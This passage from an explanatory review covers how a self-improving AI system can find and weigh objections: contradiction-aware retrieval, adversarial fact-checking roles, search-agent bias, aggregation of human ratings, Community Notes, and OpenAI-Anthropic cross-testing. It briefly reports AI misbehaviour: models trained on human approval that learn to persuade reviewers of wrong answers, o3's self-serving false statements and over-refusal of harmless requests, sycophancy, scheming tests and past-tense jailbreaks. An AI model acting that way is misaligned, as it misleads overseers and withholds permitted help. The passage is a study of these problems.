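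On a test set adapted from HotpotQA, adding *H* raised a standard ranking score, which has a maximum of 1, from about 0.60 to 0.97. This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases, and the two differed in style. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, found that the contradictions contained more denials. When they replaced each query's learned representation with an average one, SparseCL kept 63% of its gain, because much of what it had learned was to recognise passages that sound like contradictions, regardless of the query.

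Banerjee and Usbeck's own retriever, MOLDCAST, describes each passage by several "slots". For each slot, a passage has a commitment between 0 and 1, for whether it fills the slot, and a list of numbers, its values, for what it fills it with. Suppose that in a given slot a query has commitment *a* and values *u*, and a document has commitment *b* and values *w*. The clash between the two passages is the average, over all slots, of

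$$a\,b\,\lVert u - w\rVert^2$$

A belief and its paraphrase can have the same slot values, so the clash between them is zero. Both clash with a passage that has different values. If the document fills a slot that the query leaves empty, the extra fact does not add to the clash. Expanding the square turns the whole score into a single dot product of two lists of numbers, so an ordinary search index can apply it to millions of passages.

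Banerjee and Usbeck built a new test from real Wikipedia edits to remove style as a clue. Each sentence, whether from before or after an edit, is the right result for one query and the wrong result for another. MOLDCAST ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 39.9% of queries, SparseCL for 12.1% and cosine similarity for 1.2%. Choosing at random would score 50%, so even the best retriever ranks the agreeing sentence first more often than not.

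MOLDCAST detects that two numbers differ but not by how much, so a passage that says "1,250" appears to contradict "about 1,200" as strongly as one that says "9,000". In a self-improvement loop, it would produce false objections to rounded figures.

These retrievers are therefore better at finding candidate passages than at deciding which ones contradict a belief. A model that reads the belief and the passage together can make that decision more accurately. Xu and colleagues found that such a model was at least 200 times slower than comparing stored embeddings, but it is still practical for a loop to run it on a few dozen candidates.

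Keyword search seems more sensitive than embedding-based search to small reversals of meaning. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents so that they supported the opposite of an original claim. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, a standard keyword method scored the original above the edited version in 84% of pairs. Two embedding-based retrievers did so in 56% and 58%, close to chance. This sensitivity doesn't directly help a system find counter-evidence, because when the edited version is the counter-evidence, the keyword method usually ranks it lower. A query phrased as the opposite claim might reverse that ranking, but the researchers didn't test one.

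### Giving one role the job of objecting

Once the system has collected documents, it can assign a model to argue against the current answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 real-world claims. Every procedure used the same prepared evidence for a given claim and none could search, so the experiment isolates the effect of the roles.

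In "Tribunal", an advocate proposes findings about the claim, each with a quotation. A challenger, which doesn't see the advocate's reply, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications in the same passages. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without being told whether its proposer used it to support or refute the claim. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, and it either derives a verdict from the admitted findings or abstains. The results below come from using one nine-billion-parameter model in every role.

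| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had gotten right. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time. Using it only to overrule the judge gave about the same gain as five readings, at a similar cost, but also replaced seven of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones.

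The choice of auditor mattered much more than the choice of challenger. One version used a challenger that had been right on only 99 claims as a judge, with no visible harm. Hearings with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, compared with 72% to 75% for hearings with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes. Using an auditor from another developer did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's origin does not predict its errors well.

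In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The single judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the Tribunal on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage accurately but presented it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled the claim "refuted".

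The models ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may make better use of the roles. Still, a challenger confined to the system's own documents can point out a passage the system overlooked, but it can't add information the search never found.

### Failing to find, open or use the evidence

A system with a good search tool may still not benefit from it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) distinguishes three points at which counter-evidence can fail to correct an agent: the agent's searches may not return it, the agent may see it in the results but not open it, or the agent may read it and still give the wrong answer.

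The experiments used small fictional worlds so that no model could know the answers in advance. In one, the agent had to find out who wrote a certain set of tables. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, and three later records named someone else. In some trials, the user also stated a belief that the wrong person was the author and asked the agent to check. The agent had eight steps for searching and opening documents. In a further set of trials, the agent was also told to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering.

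The first three columns of figures show the effect of the wrong suggestion, in percentage points, compared with no suggestion. The last two show the effect of adding the instruction when the suggestion was present.

| Model | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Accuracy | Opened it, with instruction | Accuracy, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
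| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.5 | −42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the evidence. With the wrong suggestion, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, up from 14%, and the search tool returned documents about that person. CounterRefine also puts a candidate answer into its queries, but it always searches for the original question as well. These results are a good reason to keep that neutral query, which adds little work.

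Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it in only 39% of those trials, compared with 77% when the user had suggested nothing. Telling it to look for disconfirming evidence made it open more, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points.

GLM-5 and MiniMax mainly failed to use what they read. The instruction barely changed what GLM-5 opened, yet its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, so it must have treated the same documents differently. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. An instruction to read at least one source for each candidate had a similar effect, raising the opening rate by 4.0 points and lowering accuracy by 12.5 points. The study doesn't explain the loss, but it shows that a team can't judge contradicting retrieval by counting how many opposing documents the agent reads.

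*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that failed to use evidence in longer work. The agent tested a hypothesis on artificial data it had made itself and reported that the hypothesis was refuted. In its notes, it raised the correct objection, that the artificial data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with irrelevant comparisons. It did so even though an earlier version of its experiment, with easier data, had reached 100% accuracy.

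The history of a search also affects whether an agent finds counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps down a dead end and checked whether they changed direction. With no history, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every trial. It switched in 87% of trials after a neutral history of the same length, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Most other models showed smaller drops. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so it may be safer to start the search for counter-evidence in a new session without the record.

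The order of search results also matters. When the first page listed a document supporting the wrong candidate above one supporting the right candidate, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer clearly more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. When Xiao and Yu instead supplied all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one model. The two conditions differed in more than order, but once a loop has found a handful of relevant documents, giving the model their full text seems more sensible than letting it choose from snippets.

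When an agent has read a biased selection of documents, a team can estimate what the unread ones would have added. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) does this with a method called CESS, which combines predictions for every candidate document with the recorded probability that the agent would select it. For one public research agent, CESS estimated what the whole pool supported with 60.1% less error than averaging over the opened documents.

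Xiao and Yu's results may overstate the danger for a self-improvement loop. Their fictional documents were mostly under 20 words, and the wrong belief came from a user, so deference to the user could explain part of the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm from the user's suggestion. When agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only clear effect was an improvement. But those hypotheses were guesses about fictional people, and a system may hold more firmly to beliefs from its training or memory.

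### False documents and missing ones

A search for contradicting evidence will also find false evidence. An agent told to look for refutations may abandon a correct answer because of a page that is wrong or was planted. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of documents, some of which contained plausible misinformation. GPT-5 wrote some of the misinformation, imitating the style of the genuine evidence and inventing citations. GPT-5 also did best on the test, reaching the right conclusion in 61.5% of cases, compared with 54.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but models can't be relied on to tell true documents from false ones by their text alone.

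The safeguards in CounterRefine would not stop a planted page. Its program checks that the new answer appears in the evidence, and a forger would make sure that it does. A second page with the same claim adds little protection if both copied it from the same source. Useful checks also have to consider who published the document, when, and whether it reports the fact first-hand. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, the date and type of the record distinguished the right author from the wrong one.

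For many beliefs, nobody has written the refutation. A search won't reveal that a new experimental result is an artefact, that a private program has a bug, or that a plan will fail next month. When the search returns nothing relevant, the system may take that as confirmation or, worse, seize on something irrelevant, as the Tribunal did with the prank website. A loop needs a third outcome, besides "refuted" and "survived the search", for when the search finds nothing that bears on the belief.

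If no document contains the evidence, the system may be able to produce it. Wason's participants had nothing to look up, and they refuted their guesses by proposing a triple and hearing whether it fit the rule. Similarly, a system can test a program by running it on an input chosen to break it. It can also test a scientific hypothesis if it can run an experiment, but it must accept the result, as the agent with the artificial data shows.

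### From a repaired answer to a changed system

CounterRefine corrects an answer without changing the model, so if the same question comes up again, the system will probably draft "Collin Roesler" again and need another search. Storing the correction as a lesson, which a later section covers, would fix that one fact but would not make the system more likely to check its next wrong answer. A system can also learn to test its beliefs routinely, and two studies have tried to train systems to do this.

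Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3 models play the number game with the prompt about opposites, then trained the same models to produce the resulting tests without the prompt. The trained models found the hidden rule more often in games with new rules. They also got better at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, but untrained models improved more when given the prompt for that puzzle.

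The habit carried over in part to mathematics. Each model attempted difficult competition problems and had up to five more tries after being told that an answer was wrong. The trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% for the original, and 40% of a harder set, compared with 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 73% to 80% on the first set and from 52% to 54% on the harder one, differences small enough to be chance. Because the feedback came from outside the model, the experiment shows that training can help a model respond to an objection, but not that the model would have raised the objection itself.

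*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to look for counter-evidence during long web searches. A "Searcher" collects evidence and proposes candidate answers. A separate "Falsifier" with its own context looks for evidence against each candidate and reports whether the candidate should be rejected, survives or remains uncertain. The Falsifier also lists which conditions of the question the candidate violates and which remain unchecked. The Searcher then drops rejected candidates and runs new searches to check the remaining conditions.

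Training starts with examples of successful searches and continues with reinforcement learning. A reward for the final answer alone would give a useful refutation no credit if the search later failed. Dou and colleagues therefore reward each action by

$$A = \lambda_1 \frac{R_{\text{answer}}}{\sqrt{K}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{stage}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{turn}}$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *K* is the number of stages in the search. $R_{\text{stage}}$ rewards stages that led to an intermediate goal. For $R_{\text{turn}}$, a language model rates the action from −1 (harmful) to 2 (critical), and the formula rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The three weights add up to 1. In a search that ends in the wrong answer, an action that disproved a false candidate can still get the full $R_{\text{turn}}$ of 1, while a neutral action gets 1/3.

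Dou and colleagues report that the method improved results on five search benchmarks and reduced confirmation bias. But another language model provides the ratings used to reward refutations. If that model shares the system's false belief, it may rate a correct refutation as harmful, and training would then teach the system not to challenge the belief.

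## Recruiting human reviewers who disagree with the system and each other

Some objections are not written down anywhere, and no model in the loop would think of them. A nurse may know that her patients split a certain tablet to save money, or a speaker of a regional dialect may know that a phrase the system treats as neutral is an insult. To get this knowledge, a team has to decide whom to recruit, what to ask, whether the reviewers should work separately, and how to combine their answers. Combining the answers badly can undo good choices at the other steps, because the usual methods discard what only a minority noticed.

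### Errors of fact and differences of value

Suppose a self-improving system writes leaflets that tell patients how to take a diabetes drug. A pharmacist notices that one leaflet doubles the maximum dose. A patient who fasts during Ramadan points out that she can't follow the instruction "take with breakfast and lunch" that month. Another patient finds the paragraph about weight insulting, while his neighbour likes its bluntness.

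The dose and the fasting schedule are factual matters. One person who is right is enough, even if 99 other readers missed the problem, because someone can check the objection. The paragraph about weight raises a question of values that no reference book will settle, so the useful information is how many people object, who they are and how strongly they feel.

To find factual errors, a team needs reviewers with different knowledge, so a dietitian probably adds more to a panel with one pharmacist than a second pharmacist would. Experts have often learned the same mistakes in training. Affected users see how the work fails in practice, though they may not know why. To find contested judgements, the team also needs people who want different things. A representative sample of the public shows how common a view is, but 100 randomly chosen people will include only about two members of a group that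 makes up 2% of the population. Outside organisations bring their own tests and staff, but they need access to the system.

Reviewers also need a question that can produce an objection, such as "What would go wrong if a patient followed this leaflet?" Nobody can act on a rating from 1 to 5. Like reviewing models, people should write down their answers before they see anyone else's.

### How a majority label erases an objection

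Suppose 100 people read a reply and 15 of them say it demeans disabled people. A majority vote labels the reply harmless, and training on that label discards the 15 objections. Averaging the ratings, with harm as 1 and no harm as 0, preserves a little more information. The average is 0.15, but it would be the same if all 100 people had a slight worry of 0.15.

Most panels are much smaller than this. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how people judge generated images, notes that safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item. If each rater has a 15% chance of seeing the harm, the probability that most of a five-person panel sees it is

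$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.15^{\,j}\,0.85^{\,5-j} \approx 2.7\%$$

If five reviewers each independently have a 15% chance of noticing an objection, the probability that nobody notices it is 0.85⁵, or 44%. If nobody does, no method of combining their answers can recover the objection.

Acting on any single objection has the opposite problem. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a panel of five will flag 23% of them and a panel of 100 will flag nearly all of them. Knowing who objected helps separate a real minority view from carelessness. Suppose that 15 of 100 raters object to a reply, and that 20 of the 100 are disabled. If the objections were careless, they would be spread evenly, and about 3 of the 15 would come from disabled raters. If 12 do, carelessness is a poor explanation. A team can make this comparison only if it has kept the individual answers and knows something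 about the raters.

### Keeping the distribution or choosing a jury

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to keep the distribution of answers. A model can then learn to predict the share of people who object. If *p* is that share and *q* is the model's prediction, the usual training loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the model learns to predict 15% for the reply about disabled people. With the majority label, *p* would be 0 and the model would learn to predict that nobody objects. Someone still has to decide what share of reviewers must object before the system changes its behaviour, but they can now set that share separately for each kind of harm.

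Designers can also choose whose answers count. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each rater would answer. A designer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system reports the median juror's predicted verdict. In the 2022 study, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the outcomes.

In the example above, a random jury of 12 would contain 1.8 objectors on average. Giving half the seats to disabled raters would raise that to 3.8, far from a majority, and giving them every seat would raise it to 7.2. The designer who sets the jury's makeup is therefore making a value judgement about who should decide, but one that other people can see and dispute. Because the jurors are only predictions of real raters, they are unlikely to raise a kind of objection that those raters never raised.

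### Bridging

Bridging gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The core of the rating model predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n*:

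$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is higher for people who rate generously. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note's score is its intercept, $i_n$, which is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain.

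The program estimates all the terms together from the ratings, without being told who is on which side, by minimising the squared prediction errors. It also penalises large values, and does so more heavily for intercepts than for viewpoints, so that ratings are explained by viewpoint where possible.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the penalties and set μ and $i_u$ to zero.

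| | Helpful, among the 80 | Helpful, among the 20 | Average rating | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Note A wins on the average because its supporters are more numerous. Note B wins on the intercept because both sides like it.

This makes bridging a good way to accept a factual correction on a divisive subject, but it does not protect minorities well. If most people on both sides of the main divide see nothing wrong with the reply about disabled people, the objection gets a low intercept, just as it lost the majority vote. A loop that uses bridging for facts needs another method for harms that affect only a few people.

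### Training a writer on people's ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using these ratings to train models that write notes, an approach it called reinforcement learning from community feedback. It suggested rewarding new styles and lines of research as well as high predicted ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, the Community Writer, that learns from ratings at several points.

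A small neural network first picks out posts that are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok, one with extra training on what raters found helpful, then research each post and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent helpful notes and 100 recent notes that raters disliked, to avoid repeating mistakes. After the system submits a note, a program checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

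Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using 22% of the ratings. It chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed and saves ratings by withdrawing weak notes early, so these figures don't show that it writes better notes than people do about the same posts. Miller and colleagues also work for the company that runs the system.

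Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note from a person, and 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that people didn't have time to write one. Miller and colleagues report that human notes often did well on topics that were fast-moving or required nuance, which is where human objections would be most useful in a self-improvement loop.

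A high rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate, either. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found that 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined. A system that trains on approval may learn what persuades both sides, even on subjects where both are wrong.

### Which suggestions improve a draft

X also lets people object to a draft in writing. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses the complete record up to May, which contains 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

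Notes generally became more helpful as people commented on them, though not with every revision. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion and had helpfulness scores from before and after. The largest gains came from suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, particularly when more active volunteers made them. This supports asking reviewers what is wrong with the main claim before asking about the wording. But the study is observational, so the drafts that attracted such challenges may have differed in other ways.

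Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and it rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. That may be sensible for a fact-checking note. But in a loop with a broader purpose, a system that chooses which suggestions to adopt could correct its factual errors while ignoring most objections to its values.

Collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of raters as a major cause. The comparison is also uneven, because collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other kind of note.

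### Whether raters' backgrounds change their labels

Two datasets made it possible to study rater disagreement on a large scale. In DICES, published in 2023, large groups of people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. In PRISM, published in 2024, people from many countries held their own conversations with language models and rated the replies. In the versions used in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), the larger DICES set has 51,340 labels from 119 people, about 430 each, and PRISM has 7,517 labels from 1,303 people, about 6 each.

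Researchers can use DICES to show that two groups disagree about the same reply, but only 16 of its raters are Latino, too few to learn much about Latino raters in general. PRISM covers more people, but they discussed different topics, which makes it hard to separate differences in judgement from differences in topic. Its pool is also unbalanced despite being large and international, since 68.5% of the raters are White.

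Later work looked for the specific items on which groups disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* introduced DIVE, a set of safety ratings for pairs of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. To simulate two small panels, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings for each pair from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 pairs for bias that panels of other raters marked safe. A team with only one of these panels would have missed these disagreements.

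*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tried to find the rules behind such differences. For each demographic group in DICES, the researchers trained an interpretable model to reproduce the group's majority label, then looked for rules that appeared in one group's model but not another's. The model for college-educated raters, for example, had a distinctive rule about conversations that combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and an AI that refused to help. The researchers don't claim that education caused the difference. Using each group's majority label also hides the people who disagree with their own group, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale.

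However, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that when people chose between two courses of action, those in different demographic groups chose the one that expressed a given trait about equally often. The study used a variety of situations and 550 participants, with ten people judging each situation. Such averages can conceal disagreement, because two groups could each favour the trait half the time but in opposite situations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a demographically mixed panel will disagree about everything.

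Reviewers' backgrounds seem to matter most when the possible harm concerns a particular group, as with the biased images. For other work, the loop needs people who give different answers, and demographic variety is a rough substitute for that. A team can look for such people directly by giving candidates a trial set and recruiting those who raise sound objections that the current reviewers missed.

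### Public input into a model's principles

People can also object to the rules a system uses to judge itself. Anthropic wrote the original list of principles for Constitutional AI, the training method described earlier. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which roughly 1,000 Americans helped write another list. They voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The organisers then favoured statements that different groups of voters supported, which is a form of bridging.

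The organisers influenced the result. They supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's own list of principles. They reworded contributions, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed statements they considered irrelevant to this kind of training, such as one saying the AI should report illegal activity. Each choice has a practical justification, but the final list reflects the organisers' editing as well as the public's views.

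Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The public model showed less social bias on a test covering nine categories, such as age and disability. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model more often reframed the question positively where the other refused to answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the public model's performance equivalent or even superior.

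Public input therefore changed the model's behaviour slightly, but the experiment used only one public list of principles, from one country. People also write the principles before the loop starts. Those who agree that an AI should be unbiased may still disagree about whether a particular answer is biased, so they need a way to object to answers too.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A team whose reviewers all agree might ask one of them to argue the other side. Psychologists have compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In one experiment, which Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them always agreed with the participant that the compensation should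 be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported their original position, while real dissent led people to consider the case more broadly. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced. It tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in whether the others knew the advocate's own opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Groups with a real dissenter did better than groups with any of the three.

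In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to disagree, because a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied biased information search in 201 employees and managers, whom they placed in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that supported their preference. Assigning a devil's advocate helped less.

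Assigned roles can still be useful. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which people debate opposing plans, in 25 groups that worked on a complex plan. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

These experiments measured how dissent affects people's thinking, and a self-improvement loop may not depend on that. If reviewers submit objections separately and something else checks them, a correct objection is equally useful whether or not its author believes it. Sincerity matters more when reviewers discuss the work and decide together. It then makes sense to choose a dissenter whose own written answer already differed from the others', rather than assign the role to someone who agrees.

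### When developers test each other's models

An outside organisation can bring a set of tests that the system's developer didn't design. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team could explore every useful way of testing a model.

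OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, these two models were the best at following the developer's, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. On questions designed to elicit false statements, they refused up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

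The jailbreak tests used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable when the harmful request was put in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. But when OpenAI's staff read the replies, they concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by their automatic grader. It often marked a reply as a failure when the model had redirected the request without bluntly refusing, and this happened more often with the Claude models. An outside tester's tools can thus produce false objections when a model answers in an unfamiliar style.

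Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to VentureBeat, it found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but the other three often looked more concerning than either Claude model. These three would help simulated users with serious misuse, including making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users and endorsed their harmful decisions. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* adds that o3, the model least open to misuse, refused too many harmless requests, and that Anthropic documented o3 making self-serving false statements.

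It is less clear that either company learned of a blind spot. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It found the scenarios more novel, and some covered areas it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior." GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses, but OpenAI released it before the companies published their results and credits its own training methods, so the improvement is not evidence that the exchange helped.

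Some of the tests were also biased by the way they were written. OpenAI's staff wrote the conversations about conflicting instructions by attacking particular models, then replayed them unchanged on Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that the Claude models could have weaknesses that these conversations didn't test.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the companies came close to a second exchange in 2026. Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the article describes a legally binding agreement that covered only released models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests plausible obstacles, including that a rival could train a cheaper model on the answers it collects and that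 a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the developer releases the model anyway.

Independent evaluators avoid the rivalry but still depend on developers for access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It sometimes tests released models without the developer's involvement. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

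A developer can also receive an objection and do nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by outside organisations. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so 86% is an upper limit on the share they ignored. But an evaluator who can't see a response doesn't know whether to test for the same problem again.

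### Tired, assisted and outmatched reviewers

People are slower than models, and their attention runs out. Community Notes relies on volunteers, and a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it to everyone. Among notes that never reached a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten. The Community Writer's filters are partly a response to this shortage, but a loop that filters out everything people seem likely to reject will also lose some chances to be corrected. (Which cases deserve a person's time is a matter for a later section.)

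Paid reviewers are easier to schedule, but they may hurry or tire. Someone who labels more than 400 conversations, as the average DICES rater did, may be less careful near the end. A team can repeat a few early items later in the session and check whether the answers change. It should also shuffle the items for each person, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones.

Some reviewers hand the job to an AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. That was a small study of a task that models do easily, but the tools have improved since then and more people use them. If a reviewer pastes the work into the same model that produced it, the team pays for a human review but gets more output from that model. The error-correlation test described earlier can expose this, but a reviewer whose mistakes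 closely match a popular model's may simply find the same items hard, so the team should ask before drawing conclusions.

Even honest, well-rested reviewers can't reliably judge work beyond their skill. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check each of a model's computer programs or answers about long passages of text. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but it was better at convincing the reviewers. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. In a self-improvement loop, such reviewers would become more lenient with every round, even though they are outside the system. More time, better tools and narrower questions may help. A reviewer who can't tell whether a 500-line program is correct may still be able to run it on a case from her own work and see that the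 result is wrong.

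## Deciding which objections to accept and how to store them

A loop that takes objections from attackers, models, documents and people will receive some that are wrong. Suppose an airline's booking agent has correctly learned that customers can't use travel certificates to pay for booking changes, and a reviewer who remembers an older policy objects. If the system deletes the lesson, the agent may start offering certificates again. If it rewrites the lesson to match the objection, the agent will offer them every time, and the loop will build on the error in later work.

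### When an objection is worth acting on

Let *p* be the share of objections that are right. Each time the system acts on a right one it gains *g*, and each time it acts on a wrong one it loses *h*. The average result per objection is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,h$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

If the harm from a wrong correction is twice the gain from a right one, then *h* = 2*g* and the threshold is 2/3. If the harm and gain are equal, the threshold is 1/2.

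Each value of *p* should describe one kind of objection from one source. A reviewing model may nearly always be right when it flags a contradiction between two paragraphs but usually be wrong when it flags a command as nonexistent. A team can estimate *p* for each kind by checking a random sample of past objections.

Few sources meet the threshold on their own. In the 900-session experiment, only about three in ten of the outside reviewers' findings matched a planted error. Even if one in three was right, acting on every finding would help overall only if a wrong correction did less than half as much harm as a right one did good.

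A loop can raise the share by checking objections before it acts on them. If a check passes a share *c* of the right objections and a share *d* of the wrong ones, the share of right objections among those that pass is

$$p' = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,d}$$

If 30 of 100 objections are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then 27 right objections and 7 wrong ones pass. Of those that pass, 79% are right, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

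### Two approvals for every lesson

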